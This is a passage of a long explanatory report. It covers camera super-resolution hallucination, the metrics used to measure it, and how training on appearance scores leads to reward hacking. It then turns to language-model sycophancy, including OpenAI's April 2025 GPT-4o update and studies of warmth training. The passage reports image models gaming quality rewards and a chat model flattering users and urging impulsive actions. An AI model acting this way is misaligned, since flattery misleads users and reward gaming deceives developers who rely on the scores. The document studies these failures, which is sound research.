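Stretching the contrast works in this example because Y carries some information about X. But when a phone enlarges a patch of 15 pixels to 240, the measurement contains no information about much of the detail. Suppose a picture consists of two independent numbers, each with variance 1, and the camera records the first exactly but misses the second. The most accurate output sets the second number to its average, with an error of 1. That average is the same for every picture, so there is no contrast to stretch. Realistic software has to fill in the number at random, which doubles the error to 2.

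Freirich and colleagues show that random drawing is the best realistic method in cases like this, where the camera captures some components perfectly and others not at all. They expect most practical cases to lie in between, so software that draws at random usually gives up more accuracy than it needs to. They also show that, for bell-curve pictures with more unknowns than measurements, the best realistic output contains a random part that is independent of both the scene and the measurement, which is the theory's closest equivalent of invented detail.

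### Realism judged against the measurement

The estimate Y/√2 passes Blau and Michaeli's test only because the observer does not see Y. An observer who had Y as well could catch it every time, since the restored number always equals Y/√2 exactly and the true number almost never does. Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024), in *Looks Too Good To Be True*, use this stricter test. For each measurement y, they compare the distribution of outputs with the distribution of true pictures that could have produced y, and then average over measurements:

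E_y[D(p_X|Y=y, p_X̂|Y=y)]

Output that is perfect by this standard is also perfect by Blau and Michaeli's, because two distributions that agree for every measurement must agree overall. The reverse does not hold, since Y/√2 is perfect by their standard but not by this one.

Suppose that, of all the signs that would produce a certain smudge, 70 per cent read "mail" and 30 per cent read "mall". To meet the stricter standard, software given that smudge has to produce "mail" 70 per cent of the time and "mall" the other 30. It will then be wrong 42 per cent of the time. Software that always produced "mail" would not meet the standard, but it would be wrong only 30 per cent of the time.

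Cohen and colleagues express the cost of realism as uncertainty, using a quantity called entropy power:

N(X|Y) = (1/2πe) · e^(2h(X|Y)/d)

In this formula, h is entropy, a measure of how spread out the possibilities are, and d is the number of values in the picture. For a single number that follows a bell curve, entropy power equals variance. Cohen and colleagues call N(X|Y) the inherent uncertainty because it is the doubt about the scene that remains after the measurement, whatever software the phone runs. They measure the uncertainty of the error, X̂ − X, in the same way.

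They prove that under perfect realism, the uncertainty in the output's error is at least twice the inherent uncertainty, N(X|Y). If realism is perfect by their standard, the output and the truth are independent draws from the same distribution once Y is fixed. By a standard inequality, the entropy power of the difference between two independent quantities is at least the sum of their separate entropy powers, and here both equal N(X|Y). In the worked example, the uncertainty rises from 0.5 to 1.0, or from 0.2 to 0.4 with the better measurement. The two higher values are also the errors of the random draws, the only estimates in the table that meet the stricter standard. For imperfect realism, the lower limit is between one and two times the inherent uncertainty and rises as realism improves.

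Cohen and colleagues' description of this as a result about hallucination is only partly right, because their measure captures how unpredictable the error is, not how large. Software that always gives the same output for the same Y adds no uncertainty, even if the output is wrong. A network that turned a certain smudge into "mall" every time would have the lowest possible uncertainty, even though it invented a letter. The theorem therefore applies most directly to software that gives different outputs for the same Y, as diffusion models can.

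In experiments on super-resolution and on filling in missing parts of images, no model combined high realism with low uncertainty. The experiments mainly used an upper bound on entropy, the measure of uncertainty, because entropy itself is very hard to estimate for whole images. This bound was calculated from the spread of the errors.

The same factor of two appears in compression, where information is lost to a limit on file size rather than to a small lens. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (Chen and Khisti, 2026) reviews results for a decoder whose output must match real data over whole sequences of values. If the encoder and decoder share no random numbers, perfect realism exactly doubles the minimum squared error, and random drawing achieves this doubled minimum. Chen and Khisti also note that judging realism given the compressed file is at least as strict as judging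 it overall, so it can never allow a lower error. In this case, the minimum error is the same under both standards.

### The balance as a setting

Engineers can choose a point on the curve during training. Blau and Michaeli show that a common way of combining two training goals,

error + λ × adversarial loss

approximately selects such a point, with a larger λ favouring realism. They trained a series of networks on the noisy digits with λ between 0 and 0.3, and the results went from blurry and accurate to sharp and inaccurate.

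The choice between accuracy and realism can also be left until someone takes a picture. Freirich and colleagues averaged the outputs of two existing super-resolution networks, one accurate and one realistic, in different proportions. One blend was more realistic by their measure than a third network and had almost the same error (18.15, against 18.09 for the third network).

Zilberstein, Mardani and Segarra obtained a similar control from a single network in *Flow Map Denoisers* (June 2026). They build on flow matching, which trains a network to carry random noise at time 0 along a path to a clean image at time 1. At each point, the network gives the direction and speed of change, called the velocity. Starting from a noisy image at time s, software can use the velocity there to move in a straight line to time 1. This produces the average of the plausible clean images, which is the most accurate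 estimate. If the software follows the curved path instead, it produces a realistic image.

A flow map is a network that predicts the average velocity between s and any later time t. Zilberstein and colleagues use that average for the jump:

D(x) = x + (1 − s) · v(x, s, t)

Setting t equal to s gives the most accurate estimate, setting it to 1 gives the realistic one, and values in between give intermediate results. In the worked example, the noise variance is 1, so s = ½. There, t = ½ returns Y/2 and t = 1 returns Y/√2. Setting t = ¾ returns about 0.618Y, and its error of 0.528 lies exactly on the optimal curve.

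Zilberstein and colleagues prove that this works for bell-curve signals whose components are independent and have equal variance. For photographs, they tested it only in experiments on small pictures of human and animal faces. In one test, they removed 90 per cent of the pixels from pictures of animals and had the software fill them in. Moving t from one end to the other lowered accuracy from 24.99 to 23.23 decibels, which means the squared error was about one and a half times as large. A standard score for realism, where lower is better, improved from 13.49 to 9.11.

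Changing t adds no computing time, but training took about ten days on eight processors, compared with four days for an ordinary flow model. The control worked less well when the software had to fill a large square hole, because raising t stopped giving steady improvements near the realistic end.

This method gives the same output for the same input and any added noise, and is designed for realism overall. Zilberstein and colleagues point out that several rival methods instead adjust how random the output is, and so are designed for realism given the measurement, the standard that Cohen and colleagues use. *Stage-wise Distortion-Perception Traversal in Zero-shot Inverse Problems with Diffusion Models* (2026) also studies movement along the curve.

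This work shows that software need not use one fixed balance between accuracy and realism for every picture, though none of it shows that a phone on sale has a control for adjusting that balance. A maker could favour accuracy for number plates and realism for foliage, or let the user decide. Shipping a single balance is also a choice, even if no one at the company thought of it as one.

### What the theorems leave open

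The theorems concern averages over many pictures, so a single picture can be both accurate and realistic. In the worked example, Y/√2 has the larger average error, but it is closer to the truth than Y/2 about 43 per cent of the time.

Realism is also different from liking. In the theory, the ideal output has the same statistics as real photographs, but people may prefer more vivid pictures. *Naturalness and Image Quality* (de Ridder, 1995) describes an experiment in which people preferred images that were more colourful than the ones they judged most natural. The difference was clearest at the images' original brightness and shrank as the images got darker.

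Even judgements of naturalness can favour extra colour. Mullery and Whelan (2022), in *Human vs Objective Evaluation of Colourisation Performance*, recruited 1,281 people online to compare 20 photographs with recoloured versions. The participants did not know which was the original, and rated how closely the colours matched what they would expect in real life. On average, slightly more saturated versions scored higher than the originals, while stronger saturation or any loss of it lowered the score. Mullery and Whelan could not control the participants' screens, and some originals may have been duller than the scenes they showed. Still, the result suggests that a model trained on such ratings would learn to exaggerate colour even if its developers had asked only for natural pictures.

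The worked example shows how tuning for vividness could reduce accuracy. Suppose viewers like contrast 20 per cent above the natural level, and the software stretches Y until its standard deviation is 1.2. The error rises from 0.586 to 0.743, and the output becomes less realistic. The tradeoff between accuracy and realism can justify the earlier rise from 0.5 to 0.586, since no method of this kind reaches full realism with a smaller error. The further rise to 0.743 falls outside that tradeoff because it makes the picture worse by both measures, and it is worthwhile only because people like the result.

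A phone can also disclose invented detail without contradicting the theorems, which limit only what a single output picture can achieve. It can store or display the original, or a mask of doubtful regions, alongside that picture. In the worked example, a note of the scale factor would be enough, because dividing Y/√2 by √2 gives Y/2, the most accurate estimate. Randomly drawn detail is harder to undo, so the phone would have to save the earlier version or a means of rebuilding it, as in Masud and colleagues' method. These additions leave the realistic picture's pixels unchanged, so they don't make it less realistic or less accurate.

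## Laboratory experiments on image models: measuring and rewarding invented detail

Researchers use open super-resolution models to study how the training goal changes a model's pictures, because outsiders cannot retrain a phone's camera software. They train copies of one network to raise different scores, then compare the results with the ground truth. They need a separate measure of invented detail because the scores engineers normally use hardly reflect it.

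### Grading invention with a language model

Full-reference scores compare the output with the ground truth. PSNR is the squared error expressed in decibels, SSIM compares local patterns of light and dark, and LPIPS compares features that a neural network extracts from both images. No-reference scores use only the output. A common one, MUSIQ, is a neural network that predicts how people would rate an image's quality.

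Either kind of score can be higher for the less faithful picture. *VHA* (Ryou, Ha and colleagues, 2026) shows a case where PSNR is higher for a version that turns a building into a rock formation, and another where MUSIQ is higher for a version that alters a knitted texture.

In July 2025 a team from the University of Waterloo and Samsung's AI centre in Toronto proposed a direct measure of invented detail in *Hallucination Score*. Under its two-part definition, described earlier, content that does not fit the low-resolution input always counts, while other differences from the ground truth count only to the extent that they look anomalous. The team was lenient about these differences because a blurred input does not determine every detail, and few people mind if a leaf has slightly different veins.

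The team used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts text and images, as the rater. Given the ground truth, the blurred input and the output, it returns a score from 1 (severe hallucinations) to 5 (none) with a short justification. The team prompted it to ignore blur and missing detail, and to look for additions that change the meaning of the scene or look jarring. GPT-4o gave a 1 to a picture in which super-resolution had replaced a framed portrait of a dog with one of a person, and to another in which super-resolution had added people and posters to the side of a train.

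The prompt is stricter than the definition about incorrect text. The definition would largely allow a crisp "mall" on a sign that reads "mail", but GPT-4o would probably mark it down, because it has the true picture for comparison and the prompt lists incorrect text among the severe faults.

To check GPT-4o's marks, 11 people graded 276 outputs on the same scale, 92 from each of three models. The rank correlation between GPT-4o's marks and the average human mark was 0.54 (1 means the same order, 0 unrelated orders and −1 reversed orders). GPT-4o's marks differed from the human average about as much as individual raters' marks did. The team warns that correlations from fewer than 500 pictures only indicate a trend. The pictures for the human check came from a test set of 3,000. In six repeat runs on one model's outputs for the full set, GPT-4o gave nearly the same marks each time, so random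 variation in its answers probably explains little of its disagreement with people.

On those 3,000 test pictures, a generative model called PASD received a severe mark, a 1 or 2, for 56.5 per cent of its outputs. Two other generative models, SeeSR and StableSR, received such marks for 37.9 and 24.9 per cent. Swin2SR, which is not generative and tends to blur what it cannot resolve, received them for 19.3 per cent.

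The team, at a phone maker's laboratory, concluded that for digital zoom on cameras and phones, current generative models "cannot be trusted to output acceptable details". The warning came a month before Google began selling the Pixel 10 Pro with a diffusion model in its zoom, but it concerned research models, not Google's. The team's stated worry was that damaged-looking content would alienate users more than blur does, which would not apply to a wrong letter that is well drawn.

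Newer models still invent detail. *Detail Continuation over a Trustworthy Coarse Scale for Autoregressive Super-Resolution* (2026) applied the same grading method to 100 pictures chosen to provoke hallucination. The four models tested averaged between 2.93 and 3.31, where 3 means mild hallucination.

### Asking the same questions of two pictures

A single mark out of five does not show how much each detail contributed. Ryou and colleagues, at Seoul National University, break the judgement into many small questions. Their definition is also broader, covering any loss or alteration of what the ground truth shows and any addition it does not support.

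Their method, VHA, uses a vision-language model, which answers questions about images. The model first lists things visible in the true picture in six categories: scene, objects, text, colour, edges and texture. It writes a question and a short answer for each item, then does the same for the super-resolved picture so that the questions also cover things that appear only there.

Next, the method measures how strongly each picture supports each answer. The support, s, is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the answer when it has the picture, minus the same quantity when it has only the question. The final score, H, adds two averages:

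H = average of [s(truth) − s(output)] + average of [s(output) − s(truth) − 0.5]₊

Higher scores mean more hallucination. The first average covers questions from the true picture and rises when the output has lost or changed something. The second covers questions from the output and rises when the output contains something the true picture does not support. The small plus sign means that negative values count as zero, so a difference of less than 0.5 adds nothing. The method also discards questions whose answers have too little support in the picture they came from.

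To test VHA, Ryou and colleagues shrank 90 sharp photographs fourfold in each direction and restored them with six generative models, which gave 540 pairs of original and restored pictures. Two hundred people each rated 54 pairs, so each pair received about 20 ratings. The researchers told raters to judge changes in content and visual attributes and to ignore differences only in sharpness or noise.

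The table shows how well several scores matched the human ratings. The last column converts each correlation into the chance that, of two pictures chosen at random, the one people judged more faithful also gets the better score. The conversion assumes that scores and ratings together follow a bell curve, so it is only a rough guide.

| Score | What it uses | Rank correlation with people | Chance of picking the more faithful picture |
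|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | Pixels of output and truth | 0.162 | 55% |
| SSIM | Local patterns in both | 0.010 | 50% |
| MUSIQ | Output only | −0.008 | 50% |
| CLIP | General image features of both | 0.282 | 60% |
| Hallucination Score prompt | Truth, input and output | 0.543 | 69% |
| VHA | Questions about both | 0.618 | 72% |
| VHA+ | Learned imitation of VHA | 0.659 | 74% |

Choosing between these pictures by MUSIQ score would avoid invented detail no better than tossing a coin. MUSIQ may still be a good measure of how pictures look, but a sharp false texture can look as good as a sharp true one, so a score based on looks cannot separate them. SSIM compares each picture with the true image but performs no better. It responds to how much a pattern changes, while people care more about which object or word has changed.

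In the earlier study by Samsung and Waterloo, MUSIQ did slightly worse than chance. Across 12,000 outputs, its rank correlation with GPT-4o's faithfulness marks was −0.23, so pictures that MUSIQ scored higher tended to contain more hallucination. That study did not count blur as hallucination, so blur lowered the MUSIQ score but not the faithfulness mark, which may explain part of the difference.

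The comparison between VHA and the Hallucination Score prompt calls for some caution because Ryou and colleagues ran the prompt on Qwen3-VL-8B, the open model that VHA uses, rather than GPT-4o. They also instructed raters using their own definition of hallucination, which could favour a method built on that definition. The gap between 0.543 and 0.618 is therefore less reliable than the gap between either figure and MUSIQ's.

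VHA takes 101 seconds to score a pair of pictures on one graphics processor. VHA+, a small network trained to predict VHA's scores directly, takes 17 milliseconds, which is fast enough to guide the training of other models.

### Wood grain on a painted table

In one of the examples from Seoul, super-resolution added wood grain to a surface. If the surface were a painted café table in a holiday photograph, a viewer who had never seen the table would not notice anything odd about the fine, even grain.

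This barely counts as a hallucination under the definition from Samsung and Waterloo. The grain is too fine to survive shrinking, so it fits the blurred input, and it does not look anomalous. GPT-4o would probably give it a 4 or 5, because the prompt reserves a 4 for small differences in texture that people notice only on careful inspection.

VHA would treat it quite differently. Suppose each picture yields ten questions, and only the table has changed. The answer "smooth paint", to a question from the true picture, has a probability of 0.70 given the truth and 0.05 given the output, a difference in logarithms of 2.64. The answer "fine wood grain", to a question from the output, has a probability of 0.80 given the output and 0.02 given the truth, a difference of 3.69, or 3.19 after subtracting the margin of 0.5. Dividing both figures by ten and adding them gives 0.58. The six generative models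 in Ryou and colleagues' comparison averaged between 1.02 and 1.44 on RealSR, a standard set of photographs, so the grain alone would make up about half of a typical score.

The lenient definition is more useful for holiday photographs, because the owner wants a picture that looks right, and penalising every invented detail would push the software back towards blur. The strict definition is better when a photograph serves as evidence, because the additions that nobody would question then do the most harm. For example, an insurer checking a photograph of a hired car's door for scratches would need to know that the software had drawn the surface texture.

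The definitions also differ on blur. GPT-4o gives plain interpolation, which adds no detail, 4.56 out of 5 on the RealSR photographs, far ahead of every generative model tested. VHA, where lower is better, also penalises lost detail, so it gives interpolation 0.99, barely better than the best generative model's 1.02. An insurer might reasonably prefer the blurred picture because it does not show a scratch where there was none.

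Even VHA would need changes before it could certify evidence. It averages over many questions, so one wrong digit on a number plate can barely affect the score if the answers about the car, the road and the sky are correct. A test for evidence should report the worst error. It also shouldn't aim to match the judgements of ordinary raters. When Ryou and colleagues scored pictures using only the questions about colour, edges and texture, the correlation with human ratings was 0.204, compared with 0.539 for questions about scenes, objects and text. The raters evidently gave texture little weight, even though they had been asked to consider visual attributes.

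### Training on looks alone

Reward hacking occurs when training raises a score without improving what the score was meant to measure. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in super-resolution in *FinPercep-RM*. They trained each of three generative models to raise CLIP-IQA, a no-reference quality score. They then tested the models on four sets of photographs, using CLIP-IQA and several scores not used in training.

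CLIP-IQA rose in all 12 combinations of model and test set, while every other score got worse in every combination, 42 results in all. For DiT4SR on one test set, CLIP-IQA rose from 0.548 to 0.562, while MUSIQ fell from 65.0 to 63.5 and LPIPS, where lower is better, rose from 0.365 to 0.378. The changes are small but consistent. The pictures developed local flaws and an unrealistic "painterly" look. Two other training methods produced the same pattern, so the problem came more from the reward than from the training method.

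Most of those 42 results come from other no-reference scores, so they mainly show that the pictures looked worse and provide little evidence about invention. Ryou and colleagues measured invention more directly. They retrained a model called VOSR, adding different rewards to its original training goal, and tested it on RealSR.

| Extra reward | MUSIQ (higher is better) | VHA (lower is better) | PSNR (higher is better) |
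|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0 | 1.02 | 23.8 |
| MUSIQ only | 75.9 | 1.37 | 23.0 |
| VHA+ only | 51.3 | 0.87 | 25.8 |
| Both | 71.0 | 0.95 | 24.3 |

Rewarding MUSIQ alone produced the pictures with the highest MUSIQ scores, but it raised hallucination by about a third on one test set and about 70 per cent on another. This is the clearest evidence here that training for a pleasing picture can itself cause invented detail, because the model, the training data and the test photographs stayed the same while the reward changed.

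The Samsung and Waterloo team found a more misleading case, in which hallucination worsened while measures of both accuracy and appearance improved. They trained SeeSR to reduce its squared error and raise its MUSIQ score at the same time. At one setting, MUSIQ rose from 68.7 to 75.0 and PSNR rose from 23.7 to 25.6 decibels, which corresponds to about a third less squared error. But GPT-4o's average mark for hallucination fell from 2.99 to 1.61, the worst in the experiment.

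LPIPS worsened from 0.319 to 0.435, a warning sign, but an engineer who looked only at MUSIQ and PSNR would have called the result a clear success. PSNR is based on squared error, which probably depends mostly on broad areas of light and dark. A model can get those areas right and still add false fine texture, which raises MUSIQ a lot but squared error only a little.

### Putting a reference into the reward

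Most of the remedies in these papers make the reward depend on the ground truth or the blurred input as well as on how the picture looks, but they differ in how closely they make the model follow the scene.

The Samsung and Waterloo team wanted to reward low hallucination directly, but GPT-4o is too expensive to run at every training step, and its text output is hard to use as a training signal. Of the substitutes they tried, features from two general-purpose image networks, DINO and CLIP, correlated best with GPT-4o's scores, though only at about 0.3. These features reflect what a picture shows, so they should be similar for two photographs of the same window even if individual pixels differ. The team rewarded outputs whose features were similar to those of the ground truth, and added a small MUSIQ term.

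After 200 training steps with DINO features, SeeSR's average mark rose from 2.99 to 3.85, and its MUSIQ score rose slightly, from 68.7 to 70.3. PASD's average mark rose more, from 2.54 to 3.74. Both models lost some pixel accuracy, with SeeSR's PSNR falling from 23.7 to 23.0. A picture can be less accurate pixel by pixel and still show fewer wrong objects.

The team included the MUSIQ term to prevent a different kind of reward hacking. When they rewarded only similarity in DINO's final layer, the hallucination mark rose to 4.25, but MUSIQ fell to 31.7. The model had learned to avoid errors by leaving details vague, which the marking scheme allows. Ryou and colleagues' VHA+ reward had a similar effect when used alone, with a MUSIQ score of 51.3 (see table).

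Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *DP2O-SR*, used different random noise to generate up to 64 versions of each of 30,000 training photographs. They scored the versions with three full-reference and six no-reference measures, giving each group half the weight, and trained the model to favour the higher-scoring versions. In their sample pictures, a model trained only on the full-reference scores smoothed detail away, one trained only on the no-reference scores invented detail, and one trained on both kept structure while adding texture.

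Weighting looks and fidelity equally in the reward did not improve them equally. On RealSR, the smaller of the two models improved on all six no-reference scores in the reward but on only one of the three full-reference scores. Its PSNR fell from 23.6 to 22.5 decibels, which means about 30 per cent more squared error. The larger model's PSNR fell by only 0.1 decibels. Looks were apparently easier to improve than fidelity, at least for the smaller model.

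Preference tuning also corrected some invented details. Before tuning, the larger model drew a 9 on two dice that should have shown a 6; after tuning, it drew the 6. The smaller model repaired a distorted "m". These examples show that a more pleasing picture is sometimes more faithful, but Wu and colleagues picked them to illustrate their method, so we cannot tell from them how often tuning helps.

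People preferred the tuned versions to the originals in 67.5 per cent of choices for the smaller model and 69.5 per cent for the larger. Each study had 10 participants and 20 scenes. Participants saw the blurred input and the candidate outputs but not the true photograph, so they could favour a plausible detail without knowing whether it was real.

Song, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *RefReward-SR*, use the blurred input as the main reference. At least three trained annotators ranked sets of four sharp pictures against the input they came from, for a total of 4,699 ranked sets. Annotators considered whether each picture was consistent with the input and whether it was plausible on its own. Under the guidelines, annotators were to decide by their own visual preference when a realistic picture had altered the content and a faithful one had visible flaws. A reward built on these rankings therefore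 reflects taste as well as faithfulness.

Song and colleagues trained a vision-language model to reproduce the rankings. It agreed with annotators on 85.0 per cent of pairs, about as often as annotators agreed with one another. MUSIQ agreed with them on 60.9 per cent, and GPT-5.2, without special training, on 52.5 per cent. General-purpose models often gave several pictures the same score, which usually counted as disagreement, so the figure for GPT-5.2 understates its ability to spot differences.

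The sets sometimes included the real photograph. Annotators preferred the output of one model, LucidFlux, to the real photograph in 14.2 per cent of comparisons, and that of another, HYPIR, in 12.8 per cent. Some of the real photographs may have had flaws. Even so, a reward model trained on these choices learns to score some generated images above the real photograph.

When Song and colleagues used their judge to train a super-resolution model, they added LPIPS, which measures how far the output is from the ground truth, and a no-reference quality score. Without LPIPS, all six no-reference scores were higher than with the full method. MUSIQ, for example, rose from 71.7 to 74.6. But the LPIPS distance grew from 0.320 to 0.403, which was worse than the 0.338 the model had before any tuning.

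So the input-based judge could not keep the details close to the truth by itself. It has the same weakness as the sensor standard, because a judge that has only the blurred sign cannot rule out "mall" if the smudge fits both words.

Liu and colleagues changed the scorer instead. They pasted regions from flawed super-resolved pictures into real photographs 30,000 times, and trained a network to map the flaws and lower its overall score accordingly. This stricter reward made training unstable at first, so they began with a simple quality score and introduced the map in stages. For DiT4SR on the test set mentioned above, MUSIQ rose from 65.0 to 67.8 and LPIPS improved from 0.365 to 0.342. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports similar benefits from an artifact detector in models that generate pictures from text.

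Once trained, however, Liu and colleagues' scorer uses only the finished picture. It can penalise a twisted window frame, but a wrong letter that is cleanly drawn has no visible flaw for it to map. Feature similarity does compare the output with the true image, but the Samsung and Waterloo team acknowledge that plausible hallucinations may remain with their method too.

VHA+ comes closest to penalising plausible additions, since it imitates VHA, a score that counts them, but training on it also shows signs of reward hacking. When Ryou and colleagues trained VOSR on VHA+ and MUSIQ together, the VHA+ hallucination score fell by 31 per cent, while the fuller VHA score fell by only 7 per cent. On their second test set, the scores fell by 34 and 5 per cent. The model had apparently learned to lower the imitation score more than the original. Developers of chat models face a related problem when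 they train on a learned prediction of what users will approve.

### From research models to phones

These measures are tools for developers. Before a phone goes on sale, its manufacturer can photograph a scene in high quality, degrade the picture, and compare the software's reconstruction with the original. An owner who later zooms in on a distant sign has no high-quality original, so they can't use Hallucination Score or VHA to check whether the picture is right. Song and colleagues' judge needs only the blurred input, which the phone has, but it runs on a model with eight billion parameters and would still miss errors that are consistent with that input.

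The laboratory task also differs from the phone's because the damage is artificial. Ryou and colleagues made the 540 pairs in their benchmark by shrinking photographs on a computer, and the 276 pictures in the Samsung and Waterloo study came from a simulated mixture of degradations. A phone starts from a merged burst, and its own noise removal and sharpening may already have changed the detail. The RealSR photographs used in several of the training tests are closer to real zoom, because photographers took the blurred and sharp versions at different focal lengths. Wu and colleagues found that their smaller model lost more accuracy on these photographs than its results on artificial examples would suggest. Its LPIPS score improved on both sets, but TOPIQ-FR, a second full-reference score, improved on the artificial set and worsened on RealSR.

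The networks differ too, since Wu and colleagues' larger model has 12 billion parameters and a phone maker would need something much smaller or faster. A smaller network might invent more detail because it has learned less about the world, or it might invent less because its maker has restricted it to a few subjects. None of these experiments tested software from a phone on sale.

Phone makers nevertheless took part in the research. Samsung's laboratory helped create Hallucination Score, and both Wu's and Song's teams include researchers from OPPO, the Chinese phone maker. So people at these companies have studied how rewards for appearance can produce false detail, though this doesn't establish which rewards, if any, the companies used for the cameras they sell.

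An outside tester could narrow that gap by supplying the missing ground truth, as ibreakphotos did with the moon. The tester could photograph a sign or a brick wall from a distance with the phone's zoom and again from close up, then run VHA on the two pictures. Small differences in alignment would matter less than in a pixel comparison, because the questions concern the word on the sign or the pattern of the bricks. The tester could then estimate how much detail the enhancement invents by repeating this over a few hundred scenes, with enhancement on and off where the phone allows it.

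## Language models tuned on user approval

Chatbot training is sometimes better documented than the training of phone cameras. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, trained partly on a new reward based on users' ratings. It withdrew the update within days and published two accounts of what had gone wrong. The problem was sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy.

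### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains its chat models. A model first learns from example answers and then goes through reinforcement learning. This second stage works like the preference tuning of image models but combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The model's behaviour depends on how much weight each signal has.

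The April update combined several changes, including fresher data and new ways of using feedback and the model's memory of a user. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI considers this signal generally useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

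Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. Suppose, for illustration, that a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the totals are

candid: 0.8 − 0.3w  flattering: 0.6 + 0.3w

Training favours the candid answer as long as w is below one third. Any single change that raises w from 0 to 0.2 leaves that preference in place, but two such changes together raise w to 0.4, and training begins to favour flattery.

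OpenAI has not published the real weights, and it calls its explanation an early assessment. It does not report retraining the model without the thumbs signal to see whether the sycophancy disappeared. Attributing the sycophancy to the new reward is therefore a well-informed diagnosis by the people who ran the training, but no experiment has isolated that reward as the cause.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday this behaviour had led OpenAI to change the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

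OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it later admitted that its release notes contained too little information. For the 500 million people then using ChatGPT each week, the update was like a silent enhancement on a phone, since nothing in the conversation showed that the model's manner had changed.

### Tests that measured liking

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its offline evaluations, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good. In A/B tests, which compared thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. No test in the release process tracked sycophancy.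 OpenAI released the model despite the testers' reservations because of the positive signals from users.

The A/B tests were poorly suited to catching the fault because they measured much the same thing as the new reward. A model trained to earn a thumbs-up will tend to earn one in a test too, whether it has become more useful or merely more agreeable. Super-resolution models trained on a quality score had the same problem. A better test would measure something that does not depend on the user's approval, such as whether the model still points out flaws in a plan that its author is proud of.

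OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to consider blocking a launch over problems with hallucination, deception or personality, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to introduce an optional early testing phase, give more weight to hands-on testing, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

OpenAI's shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback and proposes giving heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That should help where users come to regret having been flattered. But long-term satisfaction still measures how much users like the output, and a user who never discovers that an answer was wrong has no reason to become dissatisfied with it.

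Experiments on users support OpenAI's view that feedback can favour agreeable answers. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated the quality of sycophantic responses about 9 per cent higher than that of non-sycophantic ones, both in a study of hypothetical situations and in one where they conversed with a model live. Because participants were rating quality, a developer could not remove the bias just by asking users how good an answer is instead of how much they like it. The difference is modest, but training favours the same kind of answer over many comparisons. According to the same paper, sycophantic AI can also harm users' judgement, so the answers people rated more highly were not necessarily better for them.

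### Training models to be warmer

A pleasing manner might affect accuracy even if users never rated answers. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026). They took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, balanced across types such as factual questions, creative writing and requests for advice. They told GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 responses in a warmer style, with more empathy, informality and validation of the user, but to keep the meaning and facts exactly the same. They checked a random sample of 50 rewrites.

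They trained five models on the rewritten responses: GPT-4o itself, two sizes of Meta's Llama, Mistral-Small and Qwen-32b. Human raters confirmed that the trained models seemed warmer. The original and warm versions then answered 500 questions from each of three sets, on general knowledge, common misconceptions and medicine, and all 125 questions from a fourth set on conspiracy theories.

The original models got between 4 and 35 per cent of answers wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by an average of 7.4 percentage points, ranging from 4.9 in general knowledge to 8.6 in medicine. The abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, but none of the four averages is that high. The Oxford Internet Institute's summary for general readers, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), gives the example of whether coughing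 prevents a heart attack. Most models call the idea a hoax, but a warm one might begin by calling coughing "an interesting response".

The researchers also added personal remarks to the questions. The gap in error rates between the warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when users said they were sad, and narrowed to 5.2 when they expressed admiration for the model. When users said they believed a wrong answer, such as that London is the capital of France, both kinds of model made more mistakes, but the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher. The gap was 12.1 points when users expressed both a false belief and an emotion.

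Ibrahim and colleagues considered several other explanations. The warm models were about as good as the originals at school mathematics and at refusing harmful requests, and only the smallest model did worse on a broad multiple-choice test. The warm models gave shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

The most important control used the same conversations rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Three models trained on these did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower. The preprint, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher's *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), included this control for only two models. The published version added GPT-4o, and the main estimate did not change.

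The models in this experiment learned by imitating warm text, and nobody scored their answers during training, so approval was not a reward. The experiment therefore concerns a different cause of the same fault, in which training a model to adopt a manner people like also makes it less accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models may learn to associate warmth with inaccuracy from human writing, where people often soften the truth to be kind.

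### A dispute over the cause

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues challenged this interpretation in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (October 2026). They argued that the Oxford study lacked a control in which models train on the same conversations with the responses unchanged. Training on any new material can make a model worse at tasks unlike that material, an effect known as distribution shift. The training conversations were mostly long chats, while the tests were single factual questions.

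Shi and colleagues rebuilt the data on a larger scale, with 15,870 conversations, and trained three models on both the original responses and warm rewrites. The table gives the three models' average percentage of correct answers on three question sets that the Oxford study also used.

| Question set | Before training | Original responses | Warm responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 76 | 69 | 71 |
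| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 56 | 49 | 50 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 64 | 59 | 59 |

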